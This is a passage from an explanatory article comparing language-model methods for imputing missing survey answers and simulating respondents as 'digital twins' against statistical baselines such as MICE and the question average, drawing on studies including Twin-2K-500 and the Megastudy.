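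The methods also succeed on different answers here, with exactly one of them right 20% of the time. Always picking the right one in those cases would give 61.2% accuracy, more than nine points above either method alone. Combining them therefore looks much more promising for new questions than for missing answers, although nobody knows in advance which method will be right.

GEMS is limited by having only about 200 questions from which to learn the conversion from text to lists. Accuracy fell quickly when the researchers used fewer questions, so a larger survey might improve accuracy. As in Kim and Lee's test, though, the survey contained questions very similar to the held-out ones. Pew often asks a series of questions in the same format, such as how much each of several things contributes to economic inequality, and a random split can leave most of a series in the training data.

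### The objection that surveys are not like film ratings

*Aplaud* argues that recommender methods don't suit this kind of problem. Recommenders rank items from a huge catalogue when each user has tried only a few, whereas everyone who takes a survey gets the same questions. According to the paper, survey data therefore lacks the sparsity that recommenders exploit, and has no informative patterns of items occurring together across users. The paper also says that matrix factorization and graph recommenders treat questions as meaningless codes.

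Empty cells make correlations harder to estimate, so the point about sparsity is backwards. If 1,000 people all answer questions A and B, a method can learn how the answers are correlated from 1,000 pairs, but if each question goes to a random tenth of them, only about ten people answer both.

The films someone chose to watch reveal their taste even without ratings, but when everyone answers the same questions, the choice of questions gives no information about them. A graph that joined people to questions would give everyone the same connections. GEMS avoids this by joining people to the options they picked, and *Aplaud* describes a similar method that turns each option into a separate yes/no item.

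Twin-2K-500 is a good test of the objection because it contains 297,000 of a possible 300,000 answers, and Suh and colleagues created the gaps by hiding test participants' answers. GEMS still matched the best language model on this dataset, and matrix factorization did slightly better than XGBoost with demographics. The softmax can easily model a choice of one option out of four or five, even though that task differs from ranking a catalogue.

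The data in *Aplaud* don't match the paper's description either. Pew gives some questions to only part of its panel, and between 24% and 56% of the answers were still missing after the researchers removed people with fewer than ten answers. They didn't test any recommender on these data, and mainly compared their method with GPT-5 and other ways of fine-tuning.

The objection holds for new questions, for which even GEMS needs a language model's representation of the text. But a survey with many missing answers would have the same problem.

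*Aplaud*'s own method also resembles matrix factorization, because it assumes that people differ mainly along a limited set of shared dimensions. It first fine-tunes a language model on everyone's answers, which changes the model's weights by a matrix UΣV<sup>T</sup>. It then keeps U and V fixed and fits a small matrix C<sub>u</sub> for each person, so that the change becomes U(Σ + C<sub>u</sub>)V<sup>T</sup>, plus a small extra correction. *Aplaud* compares the method to a form of tensor factorization.

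It also needs enough answers from each person to place them on those dimensions. In one *Aplaud* test on the trust-in-science survey, personal fine-tuning raised accuracy from 72.1% to 79.4% when it used all of each person's training answers. When it used only a tenth of them, accuracy fell to 69.1%, below that of the shared model.

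## Judging the completed data instead of single answers

Researchers usually fill in missing answers so that they can analyse the whole dataset, for example to find out how closely views on guns are related to political ideology. A method can predict single answers well and still distort that analysis.

Stef van Buuren, a statistician and co-author of the mice software, demonstrates this in two sections of his textbook, *How to evaluate imputation methods* and *Imputation is not prediction*. He simulates 50 people with two values each, x and y. The variance of x is 1, and y is x plus random noise with a variance of 1, so the true slope of y on x is 1. He deletes about half of the x values at random, then fills the gaps either with a regression's prediction of x from y or with that prediction plus random noise. He averages the results over 1,000 runs.

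| | Prediction | Prediction plus noise |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of a filled-in value | 0.725 | 1.025 |
| Estimated slope (true value 1) | 1.343 | 0.995 |
| 95% intervals that contain the true slope | 36% | 92.5% |

The more accurate method overestimates the slope by a third. The best prediction of x is half of y, and these predictions have a variance of only 0.5. Combining them with the real values lowers the variance of x to about 0.75 but leaves its covariance with y at 1. The slope is the covariance divided by the variance of x, so it is 1/0.75, or about 1.33, instead of 1. Adding noise to the predictions restores the lost variance and corrects the slope, even though it makes the filled-in values less accurate on average.

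### Error, width and coverage

Holtdirk and colleagues apply this standard to language models. For each survey question, they regress political ideology on people's answers and compare the slope in the completed data with the slope in the real data. They rescale both variables to a standard deviation of 1, so a slope of 0.4 means that people whose answers are one standard deviation higher are on average 0.4 standard deviations higher on the ideology scale.

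They report three measures:

- *Absolute error* is the distance between the estimated slope and the true one.
- *Interval width* is the length of the 95% confidence interval around the estimate. A narrow interval claims more precision.
- *Coverage* is the share of intervals that contain the true slope. It should be about 95%. Van Buuren's textbook treats anything below 90% as poor.

Suppose the true slope is 0.40 and a method's estimates vary from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 0.06.

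| Estimates centre on | Interval around each estimate | Width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | ± 0.118 | 0.24 | 95% |
| 0.40 | ± 0.078 | 0.16 | 81% |
| 0.34 | ± 0.118 | 0.24 | 83% |

The interval in the second row is too narrow because the method treats filled-in answers as if people had given them, which produces a standard error of 0.04 instead of 0.06. The interval in the third row has the right width, but the estimates are biased. You can't tell these two faults apart from coverage alone.

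When a language model simulates survey answers without any real ones, the answers can be biased and vary too little. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) calculated intervals from ratings that GPT-3.5 had simulated for the American National Election Studies. The intervals contained the true average in only 3% of 33 cases, because the ratings were biased and varied far less than real ones. More recently, *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that simulated answers to World Values Survey questions in Singapore had, on average, less than a quarter of the real standard deviation.

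### Filling half the answers to a question

Holtdirk and colleagues' test is easier for a language model because about half the real answers remain. They draw 500 people from a Pew poll in the OpinionQA collection and delete half of the answers to one question. They delete answers at random, mostly from people towards one end or the other of the ideology scale, or mostly from people who gave high or low answers to the question itself. Applying these five patterns to ten questions from each of 14 polls makes 700 tests. They chose questions whose slopes change most when the deletions depend on the answer, so the tests are probably harder than average.

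Every method has access to 12 facts about each person, including age, religion, party and ideology, and to the answers of the about 250 people whose answers remain in the data. For the language models, a search program finds the 10 or 100 people among those 250 who are most similar to the target person. The prompt lists their facts and answers, and the model assigns a probability to each answer the target person could give. The researchers draw five answers at random from those probabilities, one for each of five completed datasets. They chose this set-up by testing 84 candidates on a fifteenth poll, which they left out of the main comparison.

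The strongest language model they tested was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025 with downloadable weights. The errors below are medians.

| Method | Error, random gaps | Error, gaps by ideology | Error, gaps by answer | Coverage, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 real answers | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.96, 0.96, 0.96 |
| Leaving out people with gaps | 0.040 | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.96, 0.91, 0.89 |
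| gpt-oss-120b, no examples | 0.045 | 0.064 | 0.049 | 0.76, 0.65, 0.78 |
| gpt-oss-120b, 100 examples | 0.035 | 0.044 | 0.048 | 0.91, 0.88, 0.88 |
| MICE with predictive mean matching | 0.038 | 0.047 | 0.052 | 0.96, 0.95, 0.88 |

With 100 examples, the language model's errors are 0.003 or 0.004 smaller than those of MICE. None of these differences is statistically significant, and all are small compared with the error of 0.026 that comes from sampling only 500 people. The model's intervals are 16 to 27% narrower than those of MICE, but they miss the true slope more often, a difference that is significant only when the gaps in the data depend on ideology. The errors of TabPFN, the pretrained network for tables, are similar to those of both methods.

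Without examples, gpt-oss-120b has to rely on what it learned in training about how different kinds of Americans answer. Its intervals then miss the true slope between a fifth and a third of the time. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model from Alibaba, does worse, missing it about 32% to 40% of the time. Researchers usually simulate survey respondents without giving the model examples, so including them matters a lot.

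Leaving out the people with gaps does about as well as MICE or the language model in the first two settings. Neither method has a statistically significant advantage over it until the gaps depend on the answer.

An earlier version of the paper was more favourable to language models, reporting that they consistently had smaller errors than MICE and intervals two to five times narrower. Between the two versions, gpt-oss-120b's errors hardly changed, but those of MICE fell from 0.068, 0.092 and 0.068 to the figures in the table, so the language model lost its lead because the baseline improved. Leads that other studies report over a single classical method, run one way, may also depend on a weak baseline.

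MICE also needs far less computation. The statistical methods took between 1 and 7 seconds to fill in the missing answers to one question, mostly on a laptop. The language model with 100 examples took about 15 minutes on data-centre chips.

### A slope doesn't always require telling people apart

When the gaps are random, a method can pass this test without distinguishing between people. If it fills every gap with the question's average answer, the people with gaps add nothing to the covariance between answers and ideology or to the variance of the answers. If half the people have gaps, both are halved and their ratio, the slope, stays the same.

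Holtdirk and colleagues repeated the test 100 times for a question about how often people come across altered or made-up videos and images. Filling every gap with the most common answer gave a slope that was off by only 0.004 on average, with 96% coverage. When the gaps depended on ideology, coverage fell to between 33% and 36%. If most of the people with missing answers are conservatives, giving them all the same answer distorts the difference between conservatives' and liberals' answers.

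Gaps that depend on ideology therefore best show whether a method can match views to the people who hold them. In that setting, examples reduce gpt-oss-120b's error from 0.064 to 0.044, level with MICE. The model's general knowledge of American politics was evidently not enough, and it also needed other respondents' answers.

### Some topics mislead the model

Coverage for MICE never fell below 0.86 across the 14 polls. It fell as low as 0.76 for gpt-oss-120b with 100 examples and 0.50 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both language models did worst on polls about race in America and about gender and leadership.

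One question from the second of those polls asks how being ambitious affects a woman's chances of getting a top executive position. In 100 repetitions with random gaps, Qwen with 100 examples underestimated the slope by 0.141 on average, and only 19% of its intervals contained the true value. MICE was off by 0.006, and 93% of its intervals contained the true value.

Qwen's intervals missed the true slope so often because its estimates were biased, not because the intervals were too narrow. The estimates varied with a standard deviation of about 0.05, which requires an interval roughly 0.2 wide, and the actual width was 0.198. But the estimates were centred 0.141 too low, so intervals of that width should contain the true slope about 20% of the time, which is almost exactly the rate observed.

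Filling the gaps with random answers lowered the slope by only 0.085. Random answers are unrelated to ideology, so a method that lowers the slope by more than that probably produces answers that are related to ideology in the wrong direction. Copying the most common answer among the ten most similar people, without a language model, gave a slope that was off by only 0.018. Qwen's answers to this question seem to reflect a mistaken association between groups of people and their views, despite good evidence against it.

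The same model did well on the question about altered videos and images. Its coverage with random gaps was 96%, and its intervals were about a fifth narrower than those of MICE. Holtdirk and colleagues chose the two questions because one looked hard for language models and the other easy, so the results illustrate the range of performance rather than the average.

The researchers also repeated the comparison on other surveys. In German election surveys from 2021 and 2025, gpt-oss-120b's coverage was 0.78, compared with at least 0.96 for MICE. The model matched the statistical methods on a US health survey from the second half of 2024, but fell well behind MICE on two Pew polls about US politics, from July 2024 and January 2025.

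The later surveys help to check whether the results were in the model's training data. The health data came out after training ended, and the model still did well on it, so memorized results can't explain all its successes. The model did poorly on the two later Pew polls, which also came out after its training. This could be due to their timing or to their questions, which are more closely tied to ideology than those in the main comparison. Each of these extra surveys contributed only ten questions.

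Researchers could correct the bias by subtracting the model's average error on a small human sample, as in the earlier proposal for new questions. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) adds that if the model's errors vary little from person to person, the corrected estimate can be more precise than one from the human sample alone. Holtdirk and colleagues didn't test combining model predictions with human answers in this way. They point out that it usually needs a representative set of real answers, and the people who answer aren't representative when the chance of skipping a question depends on what the answer would be.

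### Asking the model several times

Drawing several answers from a language model looks like multiple imputation. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026), van Buuren derives a test from this similarity. The less information a model has, the more its repeated answers should differ.

He tested this on SQuAD, a set of factual questions that each come with a paragraph containing the answer. GPT-4o-mini answered each question ten times with the full paragraph, and ten times with each of several shortened versions, down to no paragraph. He measured uncertainty by confidence and entropy. *Confidence* is the share of the ten answers that match the most frequent one. *Entropy* is −Σ p<sub>k</sub> log p<sub>k</sub>, where p<sub>k</sub> is the share that match answer k. If the ten answers split evenly between two, confidence is 0.5 and entropy is 0.69. If five give the same answer and the other five all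 differ from it and from one another, confidence is still 0.5 but entropy rises to 1.50.

On 148 questions where the paragraph made a clear difference, accuracy fell to 0.05 as the text disappeared, but confidence was still 0.52. Entropy followed the loss of accuracy much more closely than confidence did. This is partly because van Buuren used entropy to select those questions, although the full set of 400 showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

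Without the paragraph, the model gave the same wrong answer nearly every time on about 10% of the 400 questions. When a question about American football asked what AFC stands for, it kept answering with the Asian Football Confederation. Neither measure can detect such a mistake, because consistent answers look the same whether they are right or wrong.

With opinions, unlike facts, an imputer that knows little about a person should draw from the range of answers in the population instead of becoming certain of one. In Van Buuren's example, if nothing else is known about a person, the draws for their eye colour should match how common each colour is, and learning their hair colour should narrow the draws. Predictive mean matching does something similar by copying answers from real donors.

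Intervals can have the right width and still be in the wrong place, as Qwen's were for the question about ambitious women. Proper multiple imputation draws new parameters for each completed dataset, but a language model uses the same weights for all five. An error in how the model relates ideology to opinion therefore affects every dataset and adds nothing to the variance between them.

### Accuracy picks the wrong methods

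Holtdirk and colleagues also checked whether ordinary prediction scores would have picked the best imputation methods. They ranked ten methods by how well they predicted the deleted answers, and again by the error and coverage of the slopes. The table shows the correlations between these rankings, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship.

| Prediction score | With slope error: random gaps, by ideology, by answer | With coverage, in the same order |
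|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.09, 0.26, −0.19 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.05 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.21, 0.83, 0.01 | 0.53, 0.90, −0.31 |
| Total variation distance | 0.50, 0.90, 0.08 | 0.56, 0.87, −0.26 |

For each answer option, F1 combines the share of predictions of that option that were right with the share of people who chose it that the method found. Macro-F1 averages this over the options, so rare answers count as much as common ones. Total variation distance compares the overall share of each answer in the deleted and filled-in data, regardless of which person gave it. If 60% of the deleted answers to a question with two options were "agree" and a method filled in "agree" for 70%, the distance is 0.10.

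Accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the completed data in all three settings. For example, the version of MICE that uses decision trees had the highest macro-F1 with random gaps and with gaps by ideology, but its coverage across the three settings was only 0.73 to 0.85. With just ten methods, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to stand out from chance, so the small differences in the table mean little. The high correlations for gaps by ideology are the exception, and in that setting macro-F1 or the overall shares would have been a reasonable guide.

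Methods that learn from the remaining answers fail when whether an answer is missing depends on the answer itself, because they reproduce the skew in the answers that remain. A language model without examples avoids this error because it is not given those answers. In this setting, it had the smallest total variation distance, meaning it came closest to how many people gave each answer. However, its coverage was among the lowest, and it was unreliable at predicting which people gave each answer.

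Accuracy is still a suitable score for someone who wants to predict a particular person's answer. But an accurate model may be unsuitable for filling in a dataset, and a good imputation method may look mediocre in the earlier comparisons.

### What happens when the person's other attitudes are available

The main limitation of Holtdirk and colleagues' study is that the methods were given people's demographics and ideology, but not their answers to the rest of the poll. In the General Social Survey and OpinionQA comparisons, such answers were the most useful information about individuals. MICE and gpt-oss-120b nearly tied without them, so we can't tell from this result which would gain more from having them.

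The researchers also judge each completed dataset by one slope, with gaps in only one question at a time. Real surveys have gaps in many questions at once, and researchers analyse them in many ways. The largest language model tested has 120 billion parameters, because the researchers wanted models they could run locally to keep survey data private. A current frontier model might make fewer errors about race and gender.

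An older study did use people's other attitudes, but it scored only single answers. *Predicting Missing Values in Survey Data Using Prompt Engineering* (Ji, Kim and Kim, 2024) used a Pew poll from October 2022 with about 150 questions and predicted answers to six of them, including approval of President Biden and expectations for the economy. The prompt contained up to 25 of the person's answers to related questions, and the same kind of information about one similar person for each possible answer. For a yes/no question, the prompt included one similar person who had said yes and one who had said no.

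They report that this matched or beat MICE, a similar imputation method called MissForest and a neural network for tables, with F1 gains of 5.8% to 52%. Much of the model's success depended on the similar people. Averaged over the six questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.71 with them and 0.51 without them, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.68 with them and 0.61 without.

The way Ji and colleagues chose test people gives the language models an important advantage. They made each answer equally common in the test set and balanced the language models' examples in the same way. The competing methods learned from the rest of the poll, where some answers were more popular than others. If 80% of those people are dissatisfied with the country, a regression should predict that someone is satisfied only when the evidence is strong. On a test set where half the people are satisfied, it will then wrongly label many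 of them as dissatisfied.

The test also included only 100 people, so a score around 0.7 is uncertain by roughly nine points either way. MICE produced only two completed datasets, where five are common, and ran for only two cycles. The language models' reported speed advantage depends on the task. Ji and colleagues report that the models took 4 to 6 minutes per question, while MICE and MissForest took more than four hours. In Holtdirk and colleagues' test, with one incomplete question and a dozen predictors, MICE needed only seconds.

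Neither study shows whether a language model given a person's other attitudes would produce better completed data than MICE given the same answers. A test would need to give both methods the whole questionnaire and check the slopes between several attitudes, as well as the slope between one attitude and ideology.

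## Digital twins compared with the average answer

Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to 200 of a person's statements, and most later studies gave their models far fewer. The digital twins in this section received 400 to 500 of a person's earlier answers. If a language model can infer how someone thinks from a long record, these twins should be able to do so.

### Two tests of the same twins

Researchers at Columbia University collected the Twin-2K-500 dataset in early 2025. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over four waves, which took each person nearly two and a half hours in total. The questions include 279 from personality tests, 85 from cognitive tests, and 34 on economic preferences, such as patience and risk aversion. The rest cover demographics, decisions about buying 40 products, and classic experiments on biases in judgment. The survey has little on politics, but a few scales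 measure values quite directly, including individualism, concern for the environment, and the importance of helping others compared with getting ahead.

The fourth wave repeated 88 of the questions, typically about four weeks later. The researchers left these 88 out of the personas and asked each twin to answer them. *Twin-2K-500* reports that twins running on GPT-4.1-mini were 71.7% accurate, compared with 59.2% for random guessing and 81.7% for the participants' own repeated answers. The researchers found it encouraging that the twins were 88% as accurate as the participants' repeated answers.

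Several of the same researchers then ran a harder test, usually called the Megastudy, which they report in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). They invited the participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article, and 1,784 people took part. The twins ran on GPT-4.1 and had the person's whole earlier record, but nobody's answers to the new questions.

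| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation per question |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Empty persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The person's record adds almost nothing to accuracy. A model given no information about the person is only 0.014 less accurate, and the 14 demographic facts close nearly all of that gap. The correlations are low, but the record clearly raises them. The empty persona's correlation isn't zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model responded to the wording. Some of the full persona's correlation of 0.197 may also come from these differences in wording.

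Correlation can improve without accuracy improving, because predictions can track the differences between people better without getting closer to their actual answers. Suppose two people with the same demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins based on demographics predict 3 for both, which is off by one point each time. Twins with the full record might predict 3 and 5, which are also off by one point each but put the two people in the right order. For the actual ratings of lacking control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 and the accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

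### How many human answers a twin is worth

To test how useful a twin's predictions are, Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost on the same personas. XGBoost also needs some people's answers to the target question, so they gave it between 50 and 650 answers to see how many it needed to match the twins. They did this for the 106 outcomes with enough participants.

XGBoost needed answers from about 75 people when performance was measured by accuracy. When it was measured by correlation, XGBoost needed answers from about 180 people if both methods had the full record, and about 225 if both had only demographics.

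The number is lower for accuracy because a method can score well by getting each question's average roughly right, which takes few people. The twins' average answer to a question was typically 0.35 standard deviations away from the true average. The average of n randomly chosen people has an error variance of 1/n, in squared standard deviations, so asking n people estimates the true average as well as running all the twins when 1/n = 0.35², or n ≈ 8. Peng and colleagues round this to ten.

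The figure of 180 is more favourable to the language model. Someone drafting a new question can learn about as much from the model about who will answer higher or lower as from a 180-person study, without interviewing anyone. The number depends on the competing method, though. XGBoost needs a lot of data when there are hundreds of predictors, and ridge regression might have matched the language model with fewer respondents.

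### Splitting an answer into four parts

Neither accuracy nor correlation tells us how much of a person's answer a perfect method could have predicted. Ahn and colleagues use the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 to work this out. They split each answer into four parts:

answer = question average + general tendency + specific view + noise.

The *general tendency* is how far above or below average a person answers across all questions. The *specific view* is whatever else is stable in their answer to a given question. *Noise* is whatever changes from one occasion to the next.

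Imagine that two people answer two questions twice, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | First answer | Second answer | Question average | General tendency | Specific view | Noise in first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1, question A | 90 | 80 | 60 | +5 | +20 | +5 |
| Person 1, question B | 20 | 30 | 40 | +5 | −20 | −5 |
| Person 2, question A | 30 | 40 | 60 | −5 | −20 | −5 |
| Person 2, question B | 60 | 50 | 40 | −5 | +20 | +5 |

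The last four columns follow from the answers in four steps:

1. Average each question over both people and both occasions. This gives 60 for A and 40 for B.
2. Subtract these averages to get the deviations. Person 1's are +30 and +20 on question A, and −20 and −10 on question B.
3. Average each person's two deviations on a question. For person 1 this gives +25 on A and −15 on B. The first answer to A was 5 points above its stable level, and that difference is noise.
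4. Average the stable deviations across questions. Person 1's mean is (25 − 15)/2 = +5, the general tendency. Subtracting it leaves specific views of +20 on A and −20 on B.

With real data, the mean of two answers still contains some noise, so Ahn and colleagues instead use a statistical model to estimate the variance of each part. Across 49 of the repeated questions, specific views account for 54.8% of the variance in deviations, general tendencies for 6.4% and noise for 38.8%.

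The two stable parts add up to 61.2%, the retest ceiling. The correlation between people's deviations on the two occasions is also 0.612.

Specific views can still follow a common pattern. Someone who ranks tradition highly will probably be above average on obedience in children and below average on couples living together before marriage. These two deviations may cancel out, leaving no general tendency to answer above or below average, so both count as specific views. If twins capture people's values, they should predict these specific views well.

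### The question average wins

To score predictions, Ahn and colleagues calculate

R² = [correlation of (answer − question average) with (prediction − question average)]²

over all pairs of a person and a question. An R² of 0 means that the predictions contain no linear information about who deviates from the average. A perfect prediction of the stable parts would reach the retest ceiling.

They applied this score, and ordinary accuracy, to four sets of predictions. One came from each of the two sets of twins. The third consisted of GPT-3's predictions of four political attitudes in the 2016 American National Election Studies. The fourth consisted of predictions for SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments, from a model that was fine-tuned on 170 of the experiments and tested on the other 40.

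| Dataset | Accuracy of language model | Accuracy of question average | R² of language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Election Studies | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The question average was more accurate in all four comparisons. They were uneven, because the average is computed from other participants' answers, which the models never saw. But the average uses no information about the target person, so a score of 75% on these measures doesn't show that a model has captured anything specific to that person. Where accuracy depends on the distance between prediction and answer, predicting each question's median for everyone may be an even better baseline, because the median minimizes the average error.

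The small signal in the twins' predictions is real. When Ahn and colleagues gave each Megastudy participant the predictions meant for someone else in the same study, R² never exceeded 0.04% in 10,000 repetitions. In the Election Studies, nearly all the signal comes from party identification and ideology, where R² is 19% and 21%, compared with 0.05% for patriotism.

Twins predict less accurately than the question average partly because they get the averages wrong. In the Megastudy, their average answer to a question differed from the participants' average by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale. Some errors in Twin-2K-500 are much larger. About 45% of participants refused a hypothetical vaccine that would kill 5% of those who took it but prevent a flu that kills 10%, compared with 4% of twins. Nearly 99% of twins gave the correct number of African countries in the United Nations, which few people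 know.

The size of the twins' deviations is also a problem. If s is the spread of a twin's predictions relative to the spread of real answers, and r is the correlation between them, the squared error relative to that of the question average is

1 + s² − 2rs,

assuming that the twins' averages are right. In the Megastudy, s is typically 0.63. Measured from the twins' own averages, R² is 5.7%, so r is about 0.24. The formula gives 1.10, so the twins' squared error would be 10% larger than the question average's even if they got every average right. Their deviations should be little more than a third as large. Twins vary less than people do, but still too much for how little they know about individuals.

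*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalent condition for using twins to make experiments more precise. In one Megastudy experiment on organ donation, using the twins' predictions at full weight increased the variance of the estimated effect by 36%. Setting the weight by regression instead reduced the variance by 2%.

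Correcting both faults would let a twin beat the question average, but only slightly. A predictor with an R² of 5.7% and no other errors would reduce the typical error by 1 − √(1 − 0.057), or about 3%. In the Megastudy, that would raise accuracy by less than one point.

### Richer personas, newer models and fine-tuning

More information about the person does help. With GPT-4.1 set to give its likeliest answer rather than a random draw, R² in the Megastudy rose with each step:

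| Persona | R² |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0.1% |
| Demographics | 2.2% |
| Summary of test scores and other answers | 2.5% |
| Full record | 4.4% |

Fourteen demographic facts thus provide half of what the model gets from a record of 500 answers.

Newer models did no better than GPT-4.1. On the full record, GPT-5 scored 2.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 2.8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.1% and DeepSeek 3.4%. Their answers were random draws, which add noise, so the right comparison is with GPT-4.1 under the same setting, which scored 3.1%.

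Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, ran the original Twin-2K-500 test on six other models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, so none clearly improved on GPT-4.1-mini's 71.7%. On about half the tasks, the correlation across people was no higher than random answers could produce. Using the average answer to each question gave 75.6% accuracy, which would still be well ahead after allowing for a difference of about a point between the two studies' scoring methods.

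In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) also found no reliable benefit from newer models or richer personas. They reconstructed 12 behavioural studies from Twin-2K-500 and found that twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people differed from those averages. Ahn and colleagues cite a median correlation of 0.028 from that work. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, but there is little sign so far that newer models do better.

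Fine-tuning made the predictions less accurate. Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reproduce participants' answers to the original 500 questions, then tested it on the Megastudy. The spread of its predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but its R² fell from 4.4% to 2.3%, and its typical error on question averages grew from 8.6 points to 20.3. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini lowered its R² on Twin-2K-500 from 5.3% to 0.9%.

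Fine-tuning helped a great deal on the World Values Survey and OpinionQA, probably because most of those tests used questions the models had trained on. SocSci210 allows a direct check:

| Model | R² on the 170 training experiments | R² on the 40 new experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, not fine-tuned | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned to reproduce answers | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned to prefer real answers to wrong ones | 3.7% | 1.8% |

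Both fine-tuned models beat the ordinary model only on experiments they had trained on. They had mostly learned how people answer those particular questions, which helped little with new ones.

### Policy questions

Twins do much better on the questions closest to values. One Twin-2K-500 task asked people whether they supported each of ten policies, such as increased deportations, and then what share of the public they thought supported it. For these questions, Ahn and colleagues calculated how much of the variance in deviations comes from the specific views, and how much of it each predictor recovers.

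| Questions | Stable specific views | Recovered by the person's earlier answer | Recovered by the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7% | 38.8% | 13.4% |
| Estimates of public support | 33.9% | 15.8% | 1.5% |
| The other 29 questions | 49.7% | 25.6% | 0.4% |

The twin recovers about a quarter of people's specific views on policies, but less than a hundredth on the other 29 questions, most of which come from experiments on biases in judgment. Yet specific views make up nearly as large a share of the variance on those questions as on policies. The overall figure of about a tenth averages over both groups.

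The twins may do well on political values because the persona includes the person's party, ideology, religion and churchgoing, which predict views on most policies. The released Twin-2K-500 predictions include no version based on demographics alone, so we can't tell whether the other 400 or so answers improved accuracy on these ten questions.

Even here, the twins' averages were off. A model can rank people correctly from liberal to conservative and still place nearly all of them too far to the left. About 45% of participants supported increasing deportations, while 74% of the twins opposed it.

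In the Megastudy, by contrast, Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political outcomes than on others, after allowing for differences such as sample size. Its political questions may have been less directly tied to party. For example, one of the studies asked how people view someone who donates to both parties, and a person's own party doesn't determine their answer.

### Why two studies of the same twins disagreed

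The first study of these twins found that they were 88% as accurate as people answering the same questions again, while the second concluded that they were not yet ready for use. The twins performed about equally well in both studies, with accuracy of 71.7% in the first and 74.8% in the second, and R² of 5.3% and 4.4%. The second study used new questions, which are harder, but they don't seem to explain the different conclusions.

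The studies scored the twins differently. Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the first study's measure and found that predicting the average answer to each question reaches 92.6% of retest accuracy, while the twins reach 89.0%. That measure can therefore favor a method that doesn't distinguish between people. Peng and colleagues relied mainly on correlations across people within each question, which give no credit for predicting the average.

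A correlation can mislead in the same way if researchers calculate it across questions for one person, as Park and colleagues did with their interview-based agents. Some questions get higher answers from nearly everyone, so a method that predicts higher answers to those questions will correlate with anyone's answers. In the Megastudy, this correlation averaged 0.350 for the twins and 0.415 for the question average.

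Few researchers have compared digital twins with the average answer. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that support using language models in place of human participants. Only six compared predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of those six included the average answer to each question as a baseline.

### Does the persona lack the information, or does the model fail to use it?

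A low R² could mean that the persona lacks the necessary information or that the model fails to use it. Researchers would need to ask people different questions in the first case, and find a better model or a better way of using the model in the second. Regression on the same records helps to show which explanation is right.

For each question, Ahn and colleagues trained a ridge regression to predict how far a person's answer deviated from the average, using the same records that the personas were built from. They then tested it on people who weren't in the training data.

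| Prediction | R², Twin-2K-500 | R², Megastudy |
|---|---|---|
| Question average | 0% | 0% |
| Twin | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Ridge regression on the same records | 15.4% | 9.0% |
| The person's own earlier answer | 37% | not available |
| Retest ceiling | 61.2% | not measured |

The 37% is the square of the retest correlation, 0.612. It is below the ceiling because the earlier answer also contains noise.

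The records therefore contain at least two to three times as much information as the twins used. But the regression was fitted to other people's answers to the target question, on average from about 1,200 people in Twin-2K-500 and 650 in the Megastudy. A twin has to predict how a trait such as need for closure relates to the target question without any of those answers, so it is a little unfair to say that the twins failed to use the record.

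Ridge regression also leaves most of the stable signal unexplained, reaching a quarter of the ceiling in Twin-2K-500. XGBoost performed similarly in the Megastudy, where its correlation stayed below 0.29 (an R² of about 8%) even after training on 650 people. Much of what people stably think about these questions is probably missing from their records, even though the records are long. But a method with more training data or a better model of how answers combine might extract more.

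The comparison with the ceiling is less reliable for the Megastudy because its participants answered each question only once. Ahn and colleagues assume that its answers are as stable as those in Twin-2K-500 and conclude that the twins recover 9% of specific views. If the retest correlation were only 0.3, the same predictions would recover about 26%.

The relevance of the record seems to matter more than its length. When Zhang and Ma had digital twins predict answers to a personality test, twins given only the parts of the record most related to personality did nearly as well as twins given the whole record. Arbour and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-5.4 in two Megastudy experiments. They compared GPT-5.4 with a ridge regression on ten test scores that the model had picked as relevant without seeing any outcomes.

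| Experiment | GPT-5.4 twin, correlation | Ridge regression, correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Joining a green energy plan | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Registering as an organ donor | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The persona includes a scale of environmental attitudes, which are obviously linked to views on green energy, and the twin predicted those views as well as a regression trained on real answers did. Nothing in the persona measures attitudes to organ donation, and on that topic the twin did worse than the regression, although the language model was able to choose the regression's predictors.

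That suggests a model may know more about how answers go together than it uses when it plays a person. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SYN-DIGITS*, turn this into a method for new questions:

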